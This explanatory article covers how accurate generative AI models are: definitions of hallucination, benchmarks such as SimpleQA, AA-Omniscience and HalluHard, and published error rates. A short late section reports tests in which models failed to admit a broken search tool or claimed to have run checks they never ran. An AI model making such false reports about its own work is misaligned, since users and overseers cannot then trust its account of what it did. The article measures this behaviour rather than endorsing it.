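# How accurate are generative AI models? Factual errors, wrong details and the reliability of pattern detection

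## What counts as an error when a machine generates text or images?

Generative AI models are computer programs that produce new text, images, sound or video in response to a request, called a prompt. Language models write the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Image generators make pictures from written descriptions. Most of the output looks competent and much of it is correct, but some of it contains a wrong date, quotation or visual detail that looks as finished as the rest. Any figure for how often this happens depends on what counts as an error.

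### How the models work

A language model works on tokens, which are units of text that are often pieces of words. For example, "unbelievable" might become "un", "believ" and "able". Given a sequence of tokens, the model estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Nearly all the probability falls on "Paris" after "The capital of France is", but it may be spread over many dates after "Adam Kalai was born on". The software picks one token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end of the answer.

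Engineers call the picking step sampling. In its simplest form, the software draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the more likely tokens. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent become 78, 20 and 2 percent. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token. Sampling is one reason the same question can produce different answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes a widely used chatbot that gave three different wrong dates when researchers asked for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai.

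The model consults no record of facts in this loop unless the developer adds a search tool. Any knowledge it has is stored in its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining, the first stage of training, sets these numbers by having the model predict text. For a text of tokens x₁ to x_T, it maximizes the sum of log P(x_t | x₁ … x_{t−1}), in the notation of *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). This means the model scores better when it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. A model that gave that token 90 percent loses about 0.1 on this score, and one that gave it 1 percent loses about 4.6. The score doesn't measure whether the text is true, and, as OpenAI points out, the training text has no labels that mark statements as true or false.

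The amounts of training text are very large. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open-source models, describes pretraining some of the models on about 22 trillion tokens, then training them on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully selected text.

A pretrained model continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. For *Jais 3* (2026), a set of Arabic-centred models, this took three steps. The developers first trained the models on examples of the behaviour they wanted, which left them prone to getting stuck in repetition. They then trained the models to avoid this, and finally rewarded them on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Other developers also use people's ratings of answers. Many recent systems write out intermediate steps before the final answer, generating both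 token by token in the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) credits these "reasoning systems" with particular gains in mathematics, coding and science.

The most common type of image generator uses diffusion. Developers gradually add random noise to real pictures and train a network to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, using the prompt to guide the prediction, until an image remains. Other generators divide a picture into patches, represent the patches as tokens from a visual vocabulary, and predict those tokens much as a language model predicts words. Both types learn what pictures with a given kind of description tend to look like, without being given explicit rules such as that a hand has five fingers.

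All this training makes outputs fluent, meaning that they seem well-formed and natural whether or not they are true. Fluency used to help readers somewhat in judging a text, since clumsy writing invited suspicion. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, describe current language models as "fluent by default" and conclude that seeming plausible no longer distinguishes one output from another.

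### Hallucination, factuality and faithfulness

A hallucination is a plausible statement or detail, presented as fact, that is false or has no support. A factuality error is output that conflicts with facts about the world. A faithfulness error is output that conflicts with the document, image or instruction the user gave the model. One sentence can be all three. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives the example of a news article reporting that the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary stating that the FDA rejected it.

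The two standards can also conflict. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, imagine a model that is given the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asked where Holmes lives. It answers that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. Someone who studies summaries would mark this wrong because it contradicts the supplied text, while someone who studies general knowledge would mark it right. Liu and colleagues propose that whoever designs a test should state its "reference world", the facts used to judge an answer, and which source takes priority when two conflict.

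Four cases show how much hangs on that choice.

An invented citation is the easiest error to classify. OpenAI's researchers asked a chatbot for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three incorrect titles. Each was a hallucination and a factuality error. If the user had supplied a reading list and told the model to cite nothing else, an invented title would also be a faithfulness error. If the chatbot had offered a title with "I am not sure, but maybe", Kim and colleagues would have classed the answer as expressed uncertainty rather than a hallucination.

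Now suppose that a summary of the Ebola article adds that Merck makes the vaccine, which is true but not in the article. The summary has no factuality error, but it has a faithfulness error, because the instruction was to report what the article contains. The detail is a hallucination in the sense that the source does not support it. Summarisation researchers have long counted such additions as hallucinations, as Liu and colleagues recount. The formal definition that Liu and colleagues use is more lenient. It requires a claim to be false in the reference world, and it classes a claim that the source neither confirms nor denies as "unknown". The stricter rule seems better for summaries, because readers take each sentence as a report of the source and cannot tell a true addition from a false one without opening the original. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) has a similar rule for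 vision-language models, which take in images and answer in text. Under its guidelines, annotators mark "This is a beach in Thailand" as a hallucination when the photograph shows a generic tropical beach, but accept "This is a street in Paris" when the Eiffel Tower stands in the background.

When a model repeats a popular myth, such as the claim that people use only a tenth of their brains, it makes a factuality error but not a faithfulness error, because the user supplied nothing for the answer to contradict. It is less clear whether to call this a hallucination. Some tests check output against the training data, and a myth common in that data would arguably pass them. For the person who asked, though, the answer is still a plausible falsehood stated as fact, which fits the definition, and where it came from matters mainly to whoever has to fix it.

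The six-fingered hand in a fantasy picture is the hardest of the four cases. Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection*, define hallucination for images as inconsistency with the input or with established world knowledge. A picture of a sorcerer isn't a claim about human anatomy, so it is hard to call the extra finger a factuality error, though it would be one in an anatomy textbook. It is a faithfulness error if the prompt asked for an ordinary human hand, but if the prompt asked for a six-fingered elf, only a five-fingered one would be a mistake. Usually, the prompt mentions a sorcerer but not the number of fingers. *RODS* (2025), a technical paper on diffusion models, treats extra fingers as hallucinations because no real image would contain them. Kasaei and Rohban (2025), in *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, reserve the word for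 whatever the model adds beyond the prompt, such as oranges in "a bowl of apples". Their rule would also cover many harmless details, since a picture has to show more than any prompt can specify. An unrequested sixth finger is probably best understood as breaking an unstated part of the request.

Other researchers would decide some of these cases differently. The computational linguist Kees van Deemter argued in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (2024) that the existing definitions were unsettled, and they still are. Kim and colleagues audited papers from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025 that had "hallucination" in the title, and found that only 35 percent defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work. Definitions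 of the alternative term "confabulation" also conflict. NIST, the US standards agency, prefers this term, and its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) uses it for false content, departures from the prompt and self-contradiction. Kim and colleagues use it only for confident errors that persist however one rephrases the question.

A yes-or-no label also doesn't show how much an error matters. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, compares two mistakes in the summary of a medical consultation. Falsely reporting that the patient was vomiting could change the treatment, while falsely reporting that the patient's wife was vomiting probably would not. Reiter would also count true but misleading statements as errors. In his example, a basketball report names the Grizzlies' top scorer and then says that Isaiah Thomas scored 15 points. Most readers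 would think Thomas played for the Grizzlies, but he played against them. Checking the report one statement at a time would miss this, because each statement is true.

### Accuracy and reliability

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. Because it is an average, two systems with the same accuracy can be very different to work with. For a system to be reliable as well as accurate, its errors should be rare, occur where the user expects them, or come with a warning.

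*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistently agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, succeed when they run each task five times. One of its measures takes the share p of runs that succeed on a task, computes (2p − 1)², and averages the result over all tasks. Suppose one agent succeeds on every run of 80 percent of the tasks and never on the rest, while another succeeds on four runs out of five on every task. Both have an accuracy of 80 percent, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second 0.36. A user can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but has to check every result from the second. Across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the researchers found large gains in accuracy and only small ones in reliability. They suggest that an agent that succeeds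 on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the others may be a useful assistant but still be unacceptable working alone.

Consistency alone guarantees little, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time. This is why there is interest in warnings and in calibration, the match between a system's confidence and how often it is right. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* uses the common example of a weather forecast. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 30 percent of the days given a 30 percent chance of rain. Similarly, if only 65 percent of the answers a language model gave with 80 percent confidence were right, the model is overconfident by 15 points at that level. A well-calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who announces a 30 percent chance every morning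 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

A language model can also abstain, by declining to answer or saying "I don't know", just as a forecaster can decline to say whether it will rain on a particular afternoon three months away. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. None abstained or asked for context, and all three gave wrong expansions, one of them the name of an investment fund.

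Because accuracy counts an abstention as not correct, it can rank models in a way that few users would. OpenAI published results for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older model, o4-mini, scores two points higher on accuracy than its successor but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. Of the questions each model attempted, o4-mini got about 24 percent right and its successor about 46 percent. Neither is a good source of facts on its own, but users of the newer model have far fewer false answers to find.

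### Generating an output and detecting a pattern

Many AI systems don't generate anything in the sense described so far. When someone pays by card, a bank's fraud-alert system receives the details of the payment and returns a score, say 0.93, for how closely the payment resembles past fraud. If the score passes a threshold the bank has set, an alert goes out. This is pattern detection, in which the system only scores cases it is given, so it cannot invent a payment. It can still score an honest payment too high or a fraudulent one too low, and how useful it is depends on how often it makes each error.

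A generator has to compose its output, which can take far more forms than the two possible answers of a detector that judges whether a given date is valid. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible 20-token sequences is 1 followed by 100 zeros. Most are gibberish that a trained model will almost never produce, but the plausible ones still include many falsehoods for each truth. For example, there is one right date for a person's birthday and 364 wrong ones, all equally grammatical.

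Kalai and colleagues proved a link between generating statements and detecting errors in them. They turned a pretrained model into a detector by counting a statement as valid if the model gave it more than a certain probability, and tested the detector on an even mixture of valid statements and random errors. If the model is reasonably calibrated and possible errors far outnumber valid statements, its error rate when generating is at least about twice its error rate as a detector. Generation is harder in this sense, but the result applies to one model doing both tasks and does not imply that any particular fraud detector is accurate.

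Whether a model is detecting or generating depends on the task, and the same network can do both. A language model that may reply only "spam" or "not spam" to an email is detecting. A vision-language model that describes an X-ray in sentences is generating, even though its subject is a pattern in an image. A bank that has a language model write a paragraph explaining each fraud alert adds generation to detection, and the paragraph may cite a transaction that never took place even when the fraud score is sound.

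## How are factual errors measured?

To measure how often a model is wrong, researchers need a large set of prompts, a reference for checking the answers, and a scoring rule. The main tests compare short answers with a fixed key, long answers with Wikipedia or the web, and summaries with the document the user supplied. Each design catches errors that the others miss, and their percentages measure different things.

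### Short questions with one right answer

SimpleQA, the test behind OpenAI's figures for o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, has 4,326 questions such as "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published it in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). Human trainers wrote questions with a single answer that would not change over time, and kept only those that OpenAI's models got wrong at least once in four attempts. A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer, and the team dropped any question on which the two disagreed. A grading model compares each response with the answer key and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted.

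Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions, so Jason Wei and colleagues also calculate a combined score, 2ab/(a + b), where a is the share of all questions answered correctly and b is the share of attempted questions answered correctly. The score is low if either share is low. For o4-mini, both shares are about 24 percent, so it scores 24. Its successor answered 22 percent of all questions correctly but 46 percent of those it attempted, so it scores 30.

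AA-Omniscience subtracts points for wrong answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched it in November 2025. An automated agent writes questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities, then revises or discards ambiguous ones (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). For example, it revised a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law to specify a Privy Council case from 2020. Models answer without documents or search tools, so the test measures what they can recall. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

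A grading model then gives each response one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the answer is 24.8. A response of "25" is partially correct, since it is accurate but not detailed enough. "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, the three main measures are:

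- Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)
- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds, so a guess raises the score on average only if it is more likely right than wrong. The hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model failed to get right. It is the share of those on which the model stated something false instead of giving a partial answer or none.

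### Reading the current scores

The current version of the test, 1.1, has 3,000 questions. Its live results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first at its highest setting, with an accuracy of 79 percent and a net score of 67. The difference between the two numbers is the share of wrong answers, about 12 percent. Fable failed to get 21 percent of the questions right, so its hallucination rate is 12 divided by 21, or about 57 percent. (The published scores are whole numbers, and rounding alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 51 to 63 percent.)

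Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, and Gemini 4 Argon, at its high setting, have the lowest hallucination rates on the page, both about 4 percent. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives Argon an accuracy of 48 percent and a net score of 46, so Argon answers only about 2 percent of questions wrongly. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives Carbon an accuracy of at least 45 percent. Carbon therefore answers at most about 2.3 percent of questions wrongly, which is 4.2 percent of the remaining 55 percent. At its high setting, Carbon gets more questions right but also more wrong.

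Any two of the three measures determine the third, because N = A − H(1 − A), where A is accuracy, H is the hallucination rate and N is the net score, all written as fractions. Artificial Analysis published a net score of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, which implies an accuracy of about 65 percent. The table compares four models, with the share of wrong answers calculated from the published figures.

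| Model and setting | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | about 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 4–5% | about 37% | 54 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 17% | 17% | 48 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 2% | 50% | 46 | 4% |

Fable has the best net score of the four but the worst hallucination rate, and Argon is the reverse. Fable answers far more questions correctly than Argon, so it has few failures, but more than half of them are wrong answers. Argon fails on about half the questions, but when it does, it almost always abstains or gives a partial answer.

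A model's hallucination rate can rise without the model giving more false answers. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 20. Its rate is 50 percent, because it answered wrongly on 20 of the 40 questions it didn't get right. Its developers then train it to answer 15 of the questions it abstained on correctly. It still gives the same 20 wrong answers, but its rate is now 80 percent, or 20 of 25. A model that can answer few questions correctly can also get a low rate by abstaining, and one that abstained on every question would have a rate of zero. The third-lowest rate on the live page, 8 percent, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone.

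Such a program would also have a net score of zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models Jackson and colleagues first tested. They acknowledge this as a limitation. Only three models scored above zero at launch, and the highest score was 4.8, by Claude 4.1 Opus. Fable's 67 reflects a real improvement even though the questions have changed since then, because models scored on average 2 points lower on version 1.1 than on the original (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

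Models with similar net scores can also differ widely in how many questions they get right and wrong. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) lists scores of 42 for Argon and 43 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the original version in September 2026. Argon had an accuracy of 50 percent and a hallucination rate of 15 percent, or about 7 or 8 wrong answers per 100 questions. Astra had an accuracy of 63 percent and a hallucination rate of 51 percent, or about 19 wrong answers per 100, so its extra right and wrong answers almost cancelled out.

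Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If it does w times as much harm as a right answer does good, Fable scores 79 − 12w on 100 questions and Argon scores 48 − 2w, so they are equal when w is about 3. Someone collecting leads that they will check anyway would do better with Fable. A user who might act on a wrong drug dose would probably put w far above 3 and prefer Argon. The net score sets w at 1 for everyone, which seems low for much professional work. It also doesn't penalize abstentions, although a user who gets no answer has to look elsewhere.

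### Long answers, one claim at a time

A biography or a medical explanation may contain dozens of facts, some right and some wrong, so a single grade for the whole answer isn't very informative. In *FActScore* (2023), Sewon Min and colleagues asked language models for biographies, split each one into "atomic facts" (short statements with one piece of information each), and checked every statement against Wikipedia. Their score is the share of statements that Wikipedia supports.

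Suppose a model writes, "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won Nobel Prizes in physics and literature." This sentence makes four claims, one each about her birthplace, her birth year and the two prizes. Her second prize was actually in chemistry, so three of the four claims are correct and the sentence scores 75 percent. When Min and colleagues had people check ChatGPT's biographies this way, the biographies scored 58 percent. They also built an automated version in which one model splits the text into claims and another looks up each one.

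A model can get a high FActScore by writing very little, since three safe statements score 100 percent. Wikipedia also has nothing on many subjects. Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind addressed both problems in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). Their LongFact set has 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, and their checking program, SAFE, works in four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into single claims.
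2. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, for instance by replacing "she" with a name.
3. It discards claims that are irrelevant to the prompt.
4. For each remaining claim, it runs several Google searches and decides whether the results support it.

If an answer has S supported claims and N unsupported ones, its precision is S/(S + N), as in FActScore. The researchers also define a form of recall, the smaller of S/K and 1, where K is the number of supported facts that a reader would want. They combine precision and recall with the same formula as SimpleQA. With K set at 64, an answer with ten claims, all supported, has perfect precision but a recall of only 0.16, and a combined score of 0.27. An answer with 64 supported claims and 16 unsupported ones scores 0.89. The second answer is more informative, but its 16 unsupported claims may mislead someone, and there is no correct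 value of K to settle which answer is better.

SAFE's ratings matched those of human annotators on 72 percent of about 16,000 claims. The researchers re-examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE correct in 76. This suggests that the program was at least as good as the paid annotators at this task, at around a twentieth of the cost, but that neither was close to perfect.

Splitting an answer into claims has weaknesses. The score depends on how finely the program splits the answer, because counting "Marie Curie was a person" as a claim raises the score without making the answer better. All claims count equally, whether they concern a drug dose or a middle name. The method also misses true but misleading statements, like those in Reiter's basketball report.

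### Answers checked against a document

Faithfulness tests give a model a text and check whether the text supports the model's output. The best-known public ranking based on such a test is the Hughes hallucination leaderboard, run by Vectara, a company that sells search and question-answering software. Vectara asks each model to summarize a set of documents using only what they contain. A smaller model, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), then compares each summary with its document and returns a score between 0 and 1 for how well the document supports it. Vectara counts a summary as a hallucination if it scores below 0.5. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries counted this way, so a summary with five invented details counts the same as a summary with one.

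HHEM is itself a pattern detector, and it judges faithfulness rather than truth. A summary that repeats a mistake in the document passes.

The leaderboard also shows how much a model's hallucination rate depends on the documents it summarizes. The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate, but Trails ChatGPT o4-mini* reports that in October 2025 a specialized model from AntGroup led with 0.6 percent, followed by Gemini 2.0 Flash with 0.7 percent. The test used fewer than a thousand documents, mostly short news articles, so the two models were about one summary apart. The next month Vectara moved to a larger set with much longer documents on subjects such as law, medicine and finance, and several leading models had rates above 10 percent. Short news stories had become too easy to tell the models apart, and low rates on them were a poor guide to accuracy on longer documents.

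Some newer tests are stricter. In a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, AI agents produce documents for 120 private tasks in 24 areas of legal practice. In Artificial Analysis's version, three grading models compare the work with the source documents, and a grader that finds a material hallucination gives the task no credit, however good the rest is. This method probably reflects how a law firm would treat an invented clause better than a percentage of supported claims does.

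### What can spoil a score

A test's answer key may contain errors. Jason Wei and colleagues had a third trainer answer 1,000 of the SimpleQA questions and estimated from the disagreements that about 3 percent of the set was faulty. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) announced corrections to the answer key for two questions in AA-LCR-25, a test that, judging by its name, has only 25. The company changed the grading model at the same time and warned that old and new scores were not directly comparable.

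Faulty answer keys matter most for models that rarely make mistakes. If 3 percent of the keys in a test are wrong, a model that answers those questions correctly will be marked wrong on all of them. That would matter little for a model that gets 20 percent of the questions wrong, but 3 percent is more than the entire share that Argon got wrong on AA-Omniscience. As models improve, faulty keys may account for a larger share of their recorded errors.

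Grading models cause a similar problem, because they may reject a correct answer in an unexpected format or accept one that is almost right. For the original AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues tested several models and chose the one that agreed best with human graders, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The current grader is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. If a grader wrongly rejected one in 100 correct answers, Argon's share of wrong answers would rise by about half a point from 25%, and Fable's by 0.8 points from 12%. A grader may also favor models from its own family. To reduce this bias, Artificial Analysis uses panels of three graders from different companies when it compares long pieces of work, but it uses a single grader for AA-Omniscience. That seems defensible, because checking a number or a name against a key depends much less on taste.

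Many tests also put each question to a model only once, so the score doesn't show how consistent the answers are. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts about text and images, grouped into families of four similar prompts. One task was to count the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right in a single attempt, but averaged 85.8 percent on a stricter measure that required consistent success within a family.

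Leaked questions can inflate scores. If questions and answers are on the public web, they may end up in training data, and a model can then recall the answers without knowing the subject any better. All of SimpleQA is public. Artificial Analysis keeps most of AA-Omniscience private and, for version 1.1, removed the 600 questions it had published with the original. It also published a new sample and found that, across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average. This small difference is weak evidence against leaks, because the company made the comparison when it released the sample, before any developer could have trained on it. It is more useful as a baseline, since a model that later does much better on the public questions than on the private ones may have trained on them.

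The revision also removed saturated questions, which almost every model answers correctly. These questions no longer help tell models apart, and they raise every model's accuracy. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and the testers remove 10 that it got right, its accuracy falls to 50 out of 90, or 56 percent, although the model hasn't changed. Its hallucination rate stays the same because the test still includes every question it failed.

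This makes it hard to explain why Argon's hallucination rate fell from 15 percent on the original version to 4 percent on version 1.1 within a month, while GPT-6 Astra's went from 51 to 50. Removing saturated questions can't have caused the fall. Correcting faulty questions might have, since a cautious model's few recorded errors are especially likely to come from wrong answer keys, but the corrections should have noticeably helped Astra too. New questions, different grading or an update to Argon could also explain it. Whatever the reason, comparing Argon's old score with another model's new one would be misleading.

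Testers also choose hard questions. The SimpleQA team kept questions that OpenAI's models had failed, and Artificial Analysis filters its questions against leading models. Fable's 12 percent therefore applies to hard questions answered without search, and is not an estimate of how often Fable is wrong in ordinary use.

Finally, "hallucination rate" can refer to different calculations. If a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and abstains on 40, its hallucination rate could be 10 percent (of all questions), 17 percent (of those it attempted) or 20 percent (of those it didn't get right). News reports often mix these up. An article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, describes the AA-Omniscience rate as the share of all answers that are wrong, and reports a model with 54 percent accuracy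 and a rate of 88 percent. Under that definition, the model's right and wrong answers would add up to 142 percent. Voss makes the same mistake by reporting that Gemini 4 Carbon hallucinates 4.2 percent of the time, which is nearly twice the share of questions it got wrong.

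## How often are current models wrong in realistic use?

People mostly ask chatbots easier questions than those in AA-Omniscience, often with search available, and then follow up on the answer. In OpenAI's sample of such everyday conversations, a leading model from 2025 made a major factual error in about 1 in 20 answers. On difficult professional questions that call for citations, the best system in a 2026 test failed on about 3 in 10 claims.

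### Everyday conversations

OpenAI's 2025 chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* has the figures closest to ordinary use. It compares four models on real ChatGPT traffic with web search switched on. GPT-5-thinking and o3 reason before they answer, while GPT-5-main and GPT-4o answer directly.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
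|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

At these rates, someone who asked GPT-5-thinking 20 typical questions would get about one answer with a major error, compared with four or five from o3. Smaller errors were more common. GPT-5-thinking made roughly one wrong claim for every three answers, and o3 made slightly more than one per answer.

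The last column helps show whether a model made fewer errors by saying less. GPT-5-main made fewer errors than GPT-4o but also made 13 percent fewer correct claims, so part of its improvement came from shorter answers. GPT-5-thinking made only 6 percent fewer correct claims than o3 and cut the share of incorrect claims by almost two-thirds, which is a real gain in accuracy.

These figures are averages over whatever people asked, so the error rate is probably higher for someone who mostly asks specialist questions and lower for someone who mostly asks about well-known subjects.

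### Conversations that users had flagged

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI released with the model in September, gives results from a harder set of ChatGPT conversations, in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. OpenAI measured how many of the new responses contained any error and how many repeated the reported one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was much less likely to repeat the reported ones. The gains were largest at the fastest settings, where a model does little reasoning before it answers.

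OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations should be much higher than in everyday use, because the test consists of cases that had already caused trouble. The selection may also favor the newer model. If many of the flagged conversations came from Sol, the test contains an unusual number of questions that Sol gets wrong, and an equally accurate model that makes different mistakes would do better on it. OpenAI says only that the conversations came from "prior models", so the size of this effect is unknown. Users can also report only the errors they notice, so the test misses errors such as a false date that nobody questions. Errors that fool the reader are the kind most likely to do harm.

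The published numbers have been unstable. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's post announcing Astra. The first copies gave hallucination rates of 4.2 percent for Astra and 12.2 percent for Sol. A few hours later the rates were 2 percent and 9.4 percent, and by the next day OpenAI had restored the original figures. Sol's rate was nearly three times Astra's in the original figures and nearly five times Astra's in the temporary ones. The figures probably come from the test on flagged conversations, but it is unclear which of the two measures they represent.

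OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. That variation is small for a score of 80 percent, but it is about as large as Astra's whole error rate. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, pointed out that the system card doesn't give the number of test items. With 200 conversations, an error rate of 4.2 percent would have a margin of error of nearly 3 points from chance alone. With 2,000, the margin would be about 0.9 points. The difference between Astra and Sol is probably real at either sample size, but the exact ratio of their error rates is very uncertain.

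OpenAI has also changed what it counts from one release to the next. According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, which collects companies' statements, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5 percent fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance, and 37.3 percent fewer inaccurate claims on conversations that users had flagged. These percentages don't show how often either model was wrong. A 37.3 percent cut could take the error rate from 40 percent to 25, or from 4 percent to 2.5.

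They are also shares of claims, whereas the Astra card counts responses with at least one error. If an answer makes eight claims, each with an independent 4.5 percent chance of being wrong, the answer has about a 31 percent chance of containing an error. A developer could truthfully report either figure as the model's error rate, or a third figure that covers only major errors.

The model that a person uses may also differ from the one in the published results. OpenAI noted in its launch post for Astra that the scores were the maximum at any level of effort, meaning the amount of reasoning the model does. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) explains that in August 2026 the company gave free ChatGPT users a new default model and paying users an updated GPT-5.6 Sol with an effort slider. Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, kept the July version of Sol. For a while, then, two models had the same name, and an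 error rate for "GPT-5.6 Sol" could apply to either of them at any of several effort settings.

### False reports about the model's own work

Models can also be wrong about what they have just done in a task. In one test in the Astra card, OpenAI gives a model a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool doesn't work, and checks whether the model admits this in its final message. At maximum effort, Sol failed to admit it ten times as often as Astra. A second test counts misleading statements in final responses to coding tasks, such as reporting a check that the model never ran. Sol made these about four times as often as Astra.

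OpenAI chose the coding tasks because they tend to provoke false reports, so they don't show how common such reports are in normal use. False reports are easy to miss. A user can look up a date, but usually has to run the tests again to check a claim that "all tests passed".

### Difficult questions with citations

HalluHard, a test published in 2026, imitates professional research more closely than a quiz does. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, academic research, medical guidelines and programming, each followed by two more questions. The model must cite sources for its factual statements. For each subject except programming, the researchers used 100 opening questions and checked up to five claims per response, or at most 1,500 claims per model. An automated judge searched the web, opened the cited sources, including PDF files, and decided whether they supported each claim.

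For programming, the judge assessed each response as a whole, because a line of code may call a function that the model defined earlier in the same answer. The judge counted a response as a hallucination if it found an invented package, installation step or function call.

The table shows hallucination rates for the two strongest models in the original study, both from late 2025. The rate is the share of claims that failed the check or, for programming, the share of whole responses that failed.

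| Subject | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search helped most in research and medicine, where it cut Claude's error rate by almost two-thirds. It made little difference to GPT-5.2's answers about legal cases and did not improve Claude's answers about programming. Smaller models did much worse. GPT-5-nano, the weakest in the study, had an average error rate of 85.1 percent without search.

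These rates are far above those for everyday ChatGPT conversations, partly because the questions are harder and partly because the standard is stricter. HalluHard counts a claim as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't support it, even if the claim is true. For example, a correct drug dose counts as a hallucination if the model cites the wrong guideline for it. This rule makes sense for a lawyer or doctor who will rely on the citation, but a rate of 30 percent doesn't mean that 30 percent of the claims were false.

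The error rate rose with follow-up questions in the subjects that required citations. Each answer is based on the whole conversation so far, and the researchers think the model builds on its earlier mistakes. Between 3 and 20 percent of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later in the conversation. In programming, the error rate fell over the three turns, perhaps because conversations usually narrowed from building a program to fixing one part of it.

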